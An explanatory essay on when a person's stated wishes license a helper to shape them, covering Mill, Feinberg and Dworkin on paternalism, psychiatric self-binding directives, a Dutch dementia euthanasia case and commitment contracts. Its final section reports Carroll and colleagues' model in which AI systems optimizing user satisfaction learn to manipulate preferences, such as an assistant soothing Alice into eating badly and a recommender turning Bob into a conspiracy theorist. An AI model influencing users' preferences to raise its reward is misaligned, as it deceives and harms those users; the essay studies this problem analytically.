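# When a person's stated preferences permit an assistant to shape them, and when their goals should be refused

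## What the question asks, and the ideas it depends on

People who ask for help often also say what sort of person they hope to become, or what they want someone to stop them from doing. Doctors, teachers and financial advisers have always received such requests, and AI systems now receive them too. Philosophers developed most of the relevant ideas by thinking about the state and doctors, and AI researchers have since taken them up.

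A runner tells a coach, "Make me someone who never skips training." The coach has to decide what the runner has permitted. The request surely covers a training plan, and probably a phone call at six in the morning. It is much less clear that it allows the coach to shame the runner in front of the club, keep quiet about a physiotherapist's advice to rest, or work on the runner for months until a day off feels like a moral failure. The coach also has to decide whether to serve the goal at all, because someone who never skips training will train with a fever or a stress fracture. A sensible coach might agree to help the runner stop skipping training out of laziness, but not to help them train while ill or injured.

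A *license* is permission that a helper draws from something a person has said, and having one does not show that the person's goal is good. A runner may give clear and well-informed permission in pursuit of a goal that will wreck their knees. A good goal does not imply a license either, since someone who wants to finish a first marathon may have given nobody permission to change their character in order to do it.

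### What people say, what they do and what they would approve

The runner's sentence is a stated preference, which is what a person says they want. If the runner's training log shows that they missed eleven of the last thirty sessions, nearly all of them in the rain, their behavior suggests that they prefer staying in bed to getting wet. Economists call a preference shown by behavior a revealed preference. A reflective preference is what the runner would approve after thinking it over with full information and a clear head, which is probably to train most days and rest when hurt.

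Revealed preferences appeal to designers of AI systems because a machine can collect data on behavior. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) grants this but gives two reasons for doubt. Behavior carries information only about choices that people actually face, and it is unclear why a person's behavior should have any authority over what a helper ought to do. The runner, for example, wants help to stop missing sessions, but a coach who took the missed sessions for the true preference would cancel training.

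Reflective preferences look like the better guide, but nobody can observe them, so someone, usually the helper, has to estimate what the runner would approve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats informed preferences as only a partial solution. They work well enough when a person has the facts wrong, but they give no guidance when the person's values themselves change, through drift, an act of will or a transforming experience.

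Some help changes a person's values. When a coach completes a task, such as writing a training plan, the runner judges the result by the standards they already had. Shaping is influence that changes a person's lasting habits, abilities, beliefs or values, and not only what they do on one occasion. If the coach makes the runner despise rest days, the runner will be pleased with the result, but will be judging it by a standard the coach changed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that measuring how well an AI system satisfies expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want.

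The line between the two is not sharp. A runner who follows a coach's plan for two years will end up with different habits, whether or not the coach intended it, and *Constructive Alignment* holds that people generally build their preferences through interaction instead of arriving with them complete. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes of preference, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it may have reason to ignore, and concludes that telling them apart requires knowing how the change came about.

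### Mill, Feinberg and Dworkin on interfering for someone's own good

If the coach overrides the runner for the runner's sake, this is usually called paternalism. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions for an act or omission to be paternalistic: it interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will do that person good. A license affects the second condition. If the runner really has agreed to the six o'clock call, the call is not paternalistic, even if the runner doesn't want it when it comes.

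Refusing to help fits the definition of paternalism less clearly. Dworkin describes a father who doubts a child's financial sense and leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say that the father interfered with anyone's liberty. Similarly, a coach who declines to train a runner leaves the runner free to keep running. Still, withholding help for someone's own good, without their consent, replaces their judgment with the helper's, so it is reasonable to count it as a mild form of paternalism.

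John Stuart Mill makes the classic objection to paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He argues that society may use force or penalties against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is never a sufficient reason. Where conduct concerns nobody else, other people may respond only with "advice, instruction, persuasion, and avoidance". In his best-known example, an official sees someone about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and has no time to warn them. The official may seize them, because they do not want to fall in the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the official should warn them and then let them cross, unless they are a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect.

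Mill's list allows the coach to argue with the runner and also to walk away. Shaping that is neither force nor argument is harder to place, and Mill comes closest to addressing it in his discussion of gambling houses. He argues that people must be free to give advice, but that the matter becomes doubtful when the adviser profits from it. He finds considerable force in the case for keeping people's choices free from "the arts of persons who stimulate their inclinations for interested purposes of their own", but declines to say whether it justifies punishment. A coach who charges by the session has an interest of this kind, and so does a company that earns more the longer people use its assistant.

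Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, turned Mill's exception for the delirious and the misinformed into a general test. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, he treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. A choice is fully voluntary when the person knows all the relevant facts and is under no pressure or compulsion. Neurotic compulsion, false information, excitement, drink and immature reasoning all make a choice less voluntary. The state may stop people from harming themselves only when the choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. The test is whether the choice is really the person's own, not whether it is wise.

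Feinberg tests this with the case of a patient, Mr. Roe, who asks Dr. Doe for a drug that the doctor says will injure him. If Roe denies that the drug is harmful, he is wrong about a medical fact. He has not chosen to take a harmful drug, so the state may protect him from his ignorance. If Roe says he wants the harm, his wish is so unusual that others may presume his reasoning has gone wrong and stop him, but he must be allowed the drug if he can convince an impartial panel otherwise. In the version Feinberg calls the most troublesome, Roe says the pleasure is worth the risk. If the drug gives an hour of mild euphoria and then a painful death, others may again presume that something is wrong with his reasoning. If it is more like tobacco, plenty of normal people accept risks of that size, and a ban would amount to telling Roe that the state's judgment of what is worthwhile overrides his own.

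Feinberg defends soft paternalism, which permits interference only when a choice is not both informed and voluntary. Hard paternalism permits it even when the choice is both. In his later work Feinberg asked only that a choice be "voluntary enough", and Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that the larger and less reversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be. Arneson also points out that, on Feinberg's view, even a correct prediction that the person will be grateful later does not justify interference, which bears directly on shaping. If young people choose to smoke because it suits their image of themselves, knowing that older smokers tend to regret having started, their present choice still stands.

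Arneson thinks Feinberg's case against hard paternalism fails. Paternalistic acts range from a seat-belt law, which takes away very little self-direction, to a government that dictates every choice by scripture, which takes away nearly all of it. Arneson argues that when the interference is slight and the person's good is gravely at stake, holding to an absolute ban is fanaticism. This is a strong argument against an absolute ban, but anyone who interferes still needs a weighty justification. Both men write mainly about criminal law, whereas a coach who turns down a client isn't threatening anyone with prison. Arneson finds it unclear whether Feinberg meant to bar private persons from acting for paternalistic reasons.

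Feinberg's distinction concerns how a person came to choose. Dworkin, whose essay *Paternalism* (1972) began from Mill's principle, adds a distinction between mistakes about means and mistakes about ends. A weak paternalist will correct only people's means. If someone cares more about safety than convenience, the law may make them wear a seat belt. A strong paternalist will also correct their ends, and will make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if they really do prefer the wind in their hair. Dworkin gives the example of a person about to jump from a window. If they believe they will float down, a weak paternalist may hold them back. If they are jumping because they think it important to be spontaneous, only a strong paternalist may. The runner could be in either position. If they skip rest days because they think it will make them faster, they are mistaken about training, and the coach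 can show them the evidence. If they know it will make them slower but value the unbroken record more, they have made no factual mistake.

### Can people be wrong about their own good?

Whether anything about that second runner needs correcting depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the answers into three groups.

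Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Jeremy Bentham, whose version is the simplest, measured both by their duration and intensity. On this view people can be wrong about their own good, because they can mispredict what they will enjoy. A coach who has watched forty runners give up rest days may predict better than the next runner who wants to try it. But hedonism gives little reason to object to a helper who changes people so that they enjoy whatever they end up with. Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an experience machine illustrates this weakness. The machine would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do things and not merely to feel as if they had. According to the encyclopedia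 entry, this should not be treated as a quick refutation, since a hedonist can question the intuition it rests on.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. The crudest version counts only present desires. It leaves almost no room for error about ends, and it absurdly implies that an adolescent who wants to shoot himself to spite his mother would be better off doing it. Counting desires over a whole life avoids that result but creates another. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure and causes a strong craving for itself every morning. If more satisfied desires make a better life, there is reason to start taking it. By the same reasoning, a helper can benefit someone by creating a want and then satisfying it. One repair is to give priority to desires about the shape of one's life, such as the desire not to be an addict.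 Another is to count only the desires people would have if they knew the facts. This covers the case of a monk who was raised in a monastery from childhood and chooses to stay because he has no idea what a gardener's life is like. On this version, people can be wrong about their ends only through ignorance. John Rawls's fully informed mathematician, who wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns, is therefore doing what is best for her. And since the theory counts only desires that a person actually has, giving the runner now what they *would* want if better informed does not yet benefit them.

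According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. On this view, a person can be informed, calm and contented and still be wrong about their own good, as the grass-counter probably is. Critics call this elitist. Some defenders respond with a hybrid theory, in which the items on the list benefit only people who also enjoy or want them. Others add autonomy to the list. The entry also points out that no theory of well-being settles by itself what anyone may do about it. Someone can hold a very demanding view of the good life and still strictly oppose paternalism, as Mill did on some readings.

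### Three standards for a counterproductive goal

Most goals that a helper does not share are neutral, meaning the helper has no reason to oppose them for the person's sake. A coach may think it silly to run every street in the city in alphabetical order, but should still draw up the route. A counterproductive goal harms the person who holds it, so which goals count as counterproductive depends on the standard used to judge harm.

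The most modest standard for judging a goal is the person's own other aims. If the runner wants to finish a marathon in April but also wants to train every day on an injured shin, the training will probably keep them from finishing. To say so, the coach needs to know about shin injuries and have some idea of which aim the runner cares about more, but doesn't need to bring in any values of their own.

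A second standard is the person's ability to revise their aims. The model is Mill's discussion of slavery contracts, where he argues that a person's voluntary choice deserves respect because it is evidence of what is good for them, and because their good is usually best served by letting them pursue it in their own way. People who sell themselves into slavery give up all later choices in a single act, so remaining a slave is no evidence that they still want to be one. Suppose the runner asks the coach to make them unable even to consider giving up the sport. To object, the coach has to hold that the ability to change one's mind is worth keeping, even for someone who would gladly trade it away. People dispute this value judgment. On Arneson's account, Feinberg's right of autonomy lets people sign away nearly all of their future freedom. Mill himself saw that his argument needed limits, because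 many ordinary commitments also bind people later on.

The third standard is one that the person does not accept. The coach might believe that a life devoted entirely to running is stunted, with too little friendship and curiosity, and might refuse to help a runner pursue it even though the runner has thought hard about it and disagrees. To refuse on this basis, the coach needs a complete view of what is good for people, probably an objective list, and enough confidence in it to act against the runner's informed and considered judgment. People are most tempted to apply this standard to adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to poor or unjust options.

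Ben-Moshe's argument in *Internal and External Paternalism* (2023) supports this order. He distinguishes between judging a person mistaken by a standard within their own outlook, including the outlook of their "true" or "ideal" self, and judging them mistaken by a standard wholly outside it. A physician who gives a Jehovah's Witness a blood transfusion because society thinks the patient's religion is mistaken uses an outside standard. Ben-Moshe holds that intervening on an inside standard is easier to justify, because the helper is then protecting what the person really values, and easier still if the person could come to see the point by thinking it through.

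Ben-Moshe's other example shows how quickly the modest standard can require ambitious judgments about what a person values. Mr. R., paralyzed from the neck down in a riding accident a few days earlier, asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. He has decision-making capacity, meaning roughly that he can understand and weigh the information and communicate a choice. Two years before, he told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern argues that the doctors should refuse because the trauma has cut Mr. R. off from the values he has long lived by. The intern appeals only to Mr. R.'s own values, but has to decide which of his statements expresses them. Ben-Moshe accepts that nobody can know this for certain. He says that if Mr. R. talks it through over an extended period and still wants to die, the doctors should concede that this may be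 what he really wants. Without some such limit, a helper could keep appealing to a person's "true self" to override anything the person said.

### What to ask of a license

Suppose that the goal passes. The coach still has only one sentence to go on, and needs to know several things about it.

- Who gave the license? A club that pays the coach can ask for a training plan. It is hard to see how the club could license a change in what the runner cares about.
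- When did they give it? Mr. R. gave two opposite answers two years apart. A resolution made on New Year's Day may say little about what the runner wants in March.
- How informed were they? A runner who has never heard of stress fractures has not agreed to risk one. Feinberg's sliding threshold is useful here, because a license for a harmless habit can rest on much less knowledge than a license for something that cannot be undone.
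- What does it cover? "Someone who never skips training" does refer to character, so some shaping seems to be within it. It covers one habit, and not the runner's diet, their friendships or their opinion of people who take Sundays off.
- Which methods does it allow? Agreeing to an end is not agreeing to every means. Dworkin discusses nudges, which steer people by changing how their options appear without removing any, and suggests that a nudge limits autonomy when a person who noticed it would reject it and it would then stop working. By that test an alarm clock across the room is fine, and inventing a rival who trains every day is not. Openness may also cost less than helpers fear: Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which telling people about a default option did not weaken its effect.
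- Can the person withdraw it? Mill's argument about slavery counts against any license that they can never take back. But the runner asked for help because they expected to want to back out. If a groggy "leave me alone" at six in the morning cancels the arrangement, the coach can't give the help the runner asked for, and if it doesn't, the coach is overriding a person who is, at that moment, refusing.

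## Psychiatric patients who ask in advance to be overruled

Some psychiatric patients make the same kind of request as the runner, with much more at stake. While they are well, they ask doctors to hospitalize and medicate them during a future episode of illness, even if they object at the time.

Psychiatrists and lawyers call this request a self-binding directive. It is also known as a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely, and told them to ignore his pleas for release. Most of the debate concerns bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of mania (high energy, little sleep and often poor judgment) and depression, usually with periods of good health in between.

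Suppose a woman has had three manic episodes. While she is well, she and her psychiatrist work out that each one began with her sleeping three hours a night, spending money she didn't have and stopping her medication because she felt wonderful. They write down those signs, the treatment she wants when they appear, the hospital she prefers and the longest she is willing to stay there. Months later her sister notices the signs and calls the clinic. A psychiatrist compares the woman's condition with the description and offers her the treatment. If she refuses, the clinicians treat her anyway, because she told them in advance not to accept that refusal. Once she has recovered, she and her psychiatrist can go over what happened and revise the document.

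The main attraction of self-binding directives is that they allow compulsory treatment to start earlier. Mental health laws often permit it only once a patient poses a serious risk, and by then a manic person may have lost their savings or their marriage. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023), one Dutch patient said they never reached that level of danger, so without a directive nobody could have admitted them.

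### How the Netherlands does it

The Netherlands has recognized self-binding directives in law since 2008 and rewrote the rules in 2020. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025) describe the requirements in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*. An assessor must check that the patient has decision-making capacity when making the directive, which Dutch law does not require for other advance directives. The patient must specify the conditions for involuntary treatment, the kind of care, how long it may last, how long the directive stays valid and whom to contact. Before the directive is carried out, a second, independent psychiatrist reviews the case and a judge must authorize the treatment.

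Dutch patients can withdraw a self-binding directive only by meeting the same conditions that applied when they made it, so someone in the middle of a manic episode can't simply revoke it. German law, by contrast, lets people revoke an advance directive without any formality. As Gloeckler and colleagues point out, this makes sense for directives that refuse treatment, because a patient who revokes one is only letting doctors help. If Dutch patients could revoke a self-binding directive that easily, it would fail in the situation they wrote it for.

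Very few Dutch psychiatric patients have a self-binding directive. Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven who did, along with thirteen professionals and a policy expert. The patients mostly liked the control it gave them. One had used theirs to rule out an institution where they knew too many people. Interviewees also said that a directive can make force unnecessary, because some patients accept treatment when reminded of what they decided while well.

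The failures they described were often mundane. One woman had asked for medication immediately on admission, but her outpatient team took a week to tell the ward that her directive existed. A nurse practitioner recalled a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start at once, but the authorization didn't come within the three days it should have taken. A relapse can take only a few days, so such a delay can defeat the purpose of the directive.

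A revision of the Dutch compulsory mental healthcare act, the *Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg*, went out for consultation in 2025. It would let the responsible clinician start treatment while the judge considers the application. But it would still require serious harm or a considerable risk of it, so it would do more to speed up the procedure than to let clinicians intervene earlier.

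### What people with bipolar disorder think

The largest study of patients' views comes from the UK. In 2017 researchers emailed a survey to 20,134 people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK and got usable answers from 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder. They asked whether it was a good idea for a person to state that they want their advance care plan respected even if they no longer agree with it during an episode. Of the 932, 77% answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes" and 10% answered no.

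*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the explanations that 565 of these people wrote. Of the 565, 82% were in favor of self-binding directives, 7% were ambivalent and 12% were against.

Most supporters (89%) explained their support by saying that illness distorts their thinking. Many described a sharp break between their reasoning when well and when ill. One wrote that depression makes them want to die, which they don't want when they are well. Far fewer (13%) mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment sooner. A supporter who already gives staff permission to detain them wrote that it "gives back the power to me."

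About half of the opponents raised practical worries, such as changing their mind while well and forgetting to update the plan. Two in five argued that their thinking during an episode could be valid, and the same share thought that overruling it would violate their rights or be disrespectful. One person said they were happy and productive when manic and got important things done that they couldn't do in a hospital. Their most destructive behavior came with severe depression, but they expected psychiatrists to press for treatment of both.

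Supporters were more likely than opponents to have experienced involuntary detention (36% compared with 25%), so unfamiliarity with compulsory treatment does not by itself explain their support.

The survey is good evidence that many people with bipolar disorder want this option, but its exact percentages are less reliable. The response rate among patients and carers combined was under 6%, and people interested in advance planning were probably more likely to reply. The question also began by telling respondents that some people think the idea is a good one. A bigger problem is that the question never mentioned force. An advance care plan can contain refusals as well as requests, and *Why have I not been told about this?* (Hindley et al., 2019), which reports on the same survey, found that 68% would include a refusal of some specific medication and 20% wanted to refuse all medication. Some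 of those who said yes may have been picturing doctors who honor their refusals. The written explanations reduce this worry, because most of them are about illness undermining a person's decisions, and the researchers left out 56 answers that made it unclear whether the person had understood the idea.

### The self who signs and the self who resists

The supporters' main reason is close to Feinberg's soft paternalism. The woman who signed could think clearly, knew from experience what was coming and was making a decision about her own life. Her later refusal comes from a state of mind she has described as unreliable. If doctors follow that refusal, they give more weight to a symptom than to her considered judgment.

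One objection is that when staff hold the patient down and inject her, she is saying no, and it is little comfort to her that she once agreed. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further and calls for an end to all involuntary treatment and to the capacity assessments used to justify it. The committee also supports advance planning, but Gergel and colleagues note that the two positions are hard to reconcile, since some patients want to use advance planning to request involuntary treatment.

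Whether doctors should overrule a patient at her own earlier request depends largely on whether she still has capacity when they step in. If she has lost it, someone else must decide for her, and her own instructions are a much better guide than a stranger's guess. But doctors could often treat such a patient without a directive. A directive adds most when they act early, for example after three bad nights, when she may still understand everything they tell her. If she does, they would be forcing treatment on a competent adult who may simply have changed her mind.

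Writers disagree about which situation these contracts are for. According to *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, they are usually meant for a patient who is most likely still legally competent. Most respondents in the UK survey instead assumed that doctors would act only after a clear loss of capacity. In *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 articles on the reasons for and against such directives. They favor directives that take effect only after the patient loses capacity, with independent review. Waiting for loss of capacity gives up some early treatment, but it provides a much better justification for overruling a patient who resists. That trade-off seems right when the treatment involves a locked ward.

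It also depends heavily on a judgment that can be hard to make. The UK respondents mostly described the change as unmistakable, but one of the Dutch patients, whose directive allowed for "a bit of excitement," found it difficult to say where a good mood ends and mild mania begins. Clinicians can also miss a relapse. When another patient's sister called to warn that things were going badly, staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister had been right.

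It helps that a patient with bipolar disorder usually recovers and can then say whether the treatment was what she had meant. She can also correct the directive before the next episode. One Dutch patient said that they had learned more with every episode and had made the directive more detailed each time. A patient's approval afterwards doesn't prove that the doctors were justified, and on Feinberg's view gratitude alone never could.

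### When the patient will not recover

People with advanced dementia do not get this chance. The best-known dispute about their earlier wishes is between the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who wrote on paternalism) and the law professor Rebecca Dresser. Dresser had already criticized psychiatric Ulysses contracts in the 1980s.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her regularly thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. She enjoyed her peanut butter and jelly sandwiches and liked to read mysteries, though she skipped around in them at random. Dworkin imagines that years earlier, when fully competent, Margo signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease if she developed Alzheimer's. Now suppose she catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

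Dworkin would respect the document. He separates a person's *experiential* interests, in having enjoyable experiences, from their *critical* interests, in living the kind of life they believe is good. Margo can no longer think about her life as a whole, but on Dworkin's view she still has critical interests, and she was last able to say what they were when she was competent. He calls the right to have such earlier decisions respected *precedent autonomy*.

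Dresser, in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), would treat the pneumonia. She argues that people who sign advance directives often know little about dementia and may imagine it as worse than patients find it. They may also sign without the conversation with a doctor that informed consent normally requires. She doubts that most people care as much as Dworkin thinks about giving their lives an overall shape. She also argues that Margo, as she is now, has an interest in continuing a life she enjoys, whatever she once thought of it.

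Dresser's best point seems to be the one about ignorance, but it has much less force against the woman with three manic episodes, who knows what mania is like and has seen what it did to her. People who sign a dementia directive have never had dementia, and they can't revise the document afterwards in light of how it went.

Dutch courts have ruled on a real and much harder case. As the legal scholar Buijsen recounts, a geriatrician at a nursing home in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia in 2016. Four years earlier, she had signed a declaration asking for euthanasia if she ever had to go into a nursing home. But the Dutch Bishops' Conference (2020), in its *Reaction* to the final judgment, noted that the declaration was unclear about timing, because she had wanted euthanasia at a moment she herself thought right. By the time of her death, she could no longer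 make that judgment. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and when she stirred and tried to get up, her family held her while the doctor finished.

Prosecutors argued that the patient might have changed her mind (Associated Press, 2020). A trial court acquitted the doctor of murder in 2019, and the case then went to the Supreme Court to clarify the law. *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2020) explains that the Supreme Court's ruling could no longer affect the acquittal.

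The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) held that the trial court had made no error. A doctor may follow a written request for euthanasia from someone who can no longer express their will, provided that the request specifically covers that situation. Doctors don't have to stick to the request's wording and can interpret it in light of other evidence of what the patient intended. They must not go ahead if the patient's words or behavior show that the situation described in the request has not arisen. The patient must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and the judges saw reason for the doctor to consult two independent physicians instead of the usual one.

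The judgment upholds the authority of the earlier request, as Dworkin wanted, but also requires that the patient be suffering now, a concession to the other side of the philosophical dispute. A contented patient like Margo could not qualify for euthanasia under these rules. The judgment's treatment of resistance is more troubling. The judges accepted that a doctor may give medication beforehand because the patient might behave irrationally or unpredictably. But a woman who struggles to get up may be doing so by reflex or because she objects, and a doctor who has already sedated her is less likely to find out which.

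### Putting money or screen time at stake

Economists have studied a gentler way for people to bind themselves. In a commitment contract, a person agrees to a penalty for breaking a resolution but stays free to break it.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a commitment contract with smokers in the Philippines. They offered a randomly chosen group a savings account. Those who accepted deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. They got their money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity.

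Only 11% of the smokers offered the contract signed it. Still, smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test at six months, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. The 3 points are an average that includes the 89% who declined. If the offer made no difference to them, the contract raised the pass rate among those who signed by about 27 points (3 divided by 0.11), which is a large effect on a small and unusually willing group. Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of stickK.com, a company that offers commitment contracts online, and that Zinman sat on its research advisory board.

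People seem much more willing to accept limits that are free to try. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomized experiment on social media use. According to the Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), the experiment had 1,933 participants, and one group could set a daily limit for each app on their phone, which they usually could not override immediately. Nobody paid or required them to use the feature. Brookings' *Digital addiction* reports that 89% used it anyway and that participants were willing to pay to keep it after the experiment. According to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*, social media use fell by about 22 minutes a day, and the experiment narrowed the gap between people's actual screen time and the amount they said they wanted.

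The two trials differ too much to compare 11% with 89% directly, but both involve much less coercion than a psychiatric directive. A smoker with a craving can light up and lose the deposit, and somebody who wants to keep scrolling can wait or use another device. That makes it acceptable to bind people even if they are fully competent when they change their minds. A urine test or a timer also leaves little room for dispute, whereas a psychiatrist has to judge whether a patient is relapsing. Overriding a patient's refusal by force therefore requires much stronger grounds than making someone wait to use their phone.

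### Why this license is strong, and where it fails

A good self-binding directive gives a helper far more information than the runner's single sentence gave the coach. The patient has said that she wants clinicians to overrule her, and has named the signs and the treatment. She has been through the illness before. The compulsory care ends after a period she chose, and the directive expires unless she renews it.

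The directive also permits something narrower than shaping, because the clinicians try to restore the judgment the woman had before she fell ill. She can then assess what they did by standards they didn't supply. A coach who tries to turn a runner into someone who never skips training has no earlier version of that runner to restore.

Even so, a directive can misrepresent the person who signed it. In the UK survey, one person with very controlling relatives feared what a permanent commitment might lead to. In the Dutch interviews, a psychologist described a patient with an intellectual disability whose partner had none, and thought the partner and the professionals each needed to keep a check on the other's influence. The strict rules on withdrawal stop a manic patient from canceling the directive on impulse, but they also require a healthy patient who has changed her mind to go through a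 formal procedure. If she never does, clinicians may later force a treatment on her that she had stopped wanting while she was well.

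## Alice's diet: which of a person's changing preferences to serve

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. The researchers ask which of her preferences the assistant should serve.

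Her first request resembles a self-binding directive, but Alice has not said how long it should last or what would count as really changing her mind, and wanting a burger does not show that she has lost the capacity to make decisions. Still, a refusal barely restricts her, because she can open a delivery app herself. Holding her to her word is therefore closer to enforcing a screen-time limit than to keeping her in a locked ward. It seems reasonable for the assistant to refuse her request for a burger at eleven at night and remind her why, and to drop the arrangement if she says over breakfast that she has given up the diet.

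In a second, harder version of the story, developers have trained Alice's assistant to maximize her future satisfaction. During training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it ignores her original request, soothes her and helps her eat badly. By the end Alice is truly satisfied, feels no guilt and approves of what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified by it when she made the request. Asking her what she wants no longer settles which preferences the assistant should serve, because the assistant has changed her answer.

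### A model in which preferences can change

AI researchers usually describe a task like the assistant's as a Markov decision process. The world is in some state, the system takes an action, the state changes, and a reward function scores the step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over a given number of steps (the horizon). The reward function represents what the person wants and doesn't change.

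Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- S is the set of states that the outside world can be in, such as what Alice has eaten today.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states that the person can be in, and θ stands for any one of them.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI system, such as placing an order or sending a reminder.
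- T is a transition function. Given the current state, the current θ and the system's action, it gives the probability of each possible next state and next θ.
- R is a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

T includes the system's influence on the person, because the system's action can change θ as well as the outside world. Each reward function can score any step, including steps when the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, Alice can judge a burger today, while she is worried about her health, even though she will eat it happily next month. Below, rₜ(θ) is the score for what happens at step t under the reward function of cognitive state θ.

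A cognitive state covers everything inside a person that affects how they judge a step, including beliefs, moods and appetite. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because the methods that learn reward functions from people's behavior and feedback cannot separate these influences. They agree that it would be odd to say someone's preferences have changed because they have just had breakfast, but their model does not settle what should count as a change in preferences. A sensible helper would first want to find out whether Alice is hungry or has reconsidered her diet, but the model represents both as a change in θ.

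A policy is optimal for a given θ if it maximizes expected total reward, using θ's reward function at every step. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal for every θ the person could reach. If Alice wants healthy food in every mood, the situation is unambiguous and the assistant can act on that preference.

In this model, a policy influences Alice if it changes the probability that her cognitive states will unfold in a particular way, compared with a system that does nothing. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every optimal policy for it influences her. These definitions cover accidental side effects and both good and bad influence, including a good teacher's influence on pupils.

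### Bob and the conspiracy content

Carroll and colleagues' simplest example has one state of the world and two cognitive states. Bob starts with no interest in conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can either show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist (or keeps him one), or do nothing, which lets him go back to how he was. Bob initially rates being shown the content at −100, but he would rate it at +100 as a conspiracy theorist.

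The value of doing nothing also matters. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues describe another example as mathematically identical to Bob's, and there inaction is worth 10 to the person before the influence and −100 afterwards. With those figures, a system that never shows Bob the content earns 10 points a step. A system that always shows it earns −100 at the first step, which the original Bob judges, and 100 at every later step, which the new Bob judges.

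Suppose the designers tell the system to maximize *real-time reward*, in which the person scores each step as they are at that moment. Over n steps, influencing Bob by showing him the content earns 100(n − 2), and doing nothing earns 10n. The system leaves Bob alone if it plans one step ahead (−100 against 10) or two (0 against 20). At three steps influence earns more (100 against 30), and it remains the best policy at every longer horizon. The exact value of inaction hardly affects this. If inaction were worth nothing to the original Bob, the two policies would earn the same at two steps, and influence would still earn more at three.

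Carroll and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in a wide class of cases. Their theorem covers situations with finitely many states, no randomness and two cognitive states, where the person cannot return from the second to the first. If the person's average score per step after the change can exceed the best average available without it by any fixed margin, then with a long enough horizon every optimal policy for real-time reward makes the change. This is because the loss from getting the person to change is fixed, while the benefit keeps growing. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he can change back, but it might cover Alice. Suppose a worried Alice would rate her days at 5 on average and a soothed Alice would rate them at 6. Even if irritation from the soothing took away 30 points at the start, the higher ratings would make up for it in a month.

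Shortening the system's horizon would protect Bob, but it wouldn't prevent kinds of influence that work immediately. Misleading headlines get clicks right away and only later make people lose trust in the recommendations, so a system that optimizes one step ahead will use them, while one with a longer horizon may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They also point out that a longer horizon could reward a system for getting users addicted, which takes time.

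Real-time reward could be defended on the grounds that becoming a conspiracy theorist is good for Bob if it gives him many steps at +100. This could be right on a crude hedonist view, but it requires scores from different cognitive states to be on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which adding up such scores favors influencing a person, even though both their original and altered reward functions favor inaction by 5 points at every step. The original function gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, and the altered one gives them 25 and 20. Over ten steps, a system that influences the person nine times and then stops earns 185 points in real-time reward, while one that never influences them earns 50, because the altered function gives both actions higher scores.

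The problem would remain even if Bob had given the content a much worse score than −100 to reflect how much he dreaded it. The other Bob could raise his own score in response, and the two would keep making their scores more extreme forever.

### The same numbers with a different story

Diana's example is mathematically identical to Bob's. She is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which energizes her, or leave her alone. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she is energized she wants them, including when she is tired, even though she knows she won't want them then.

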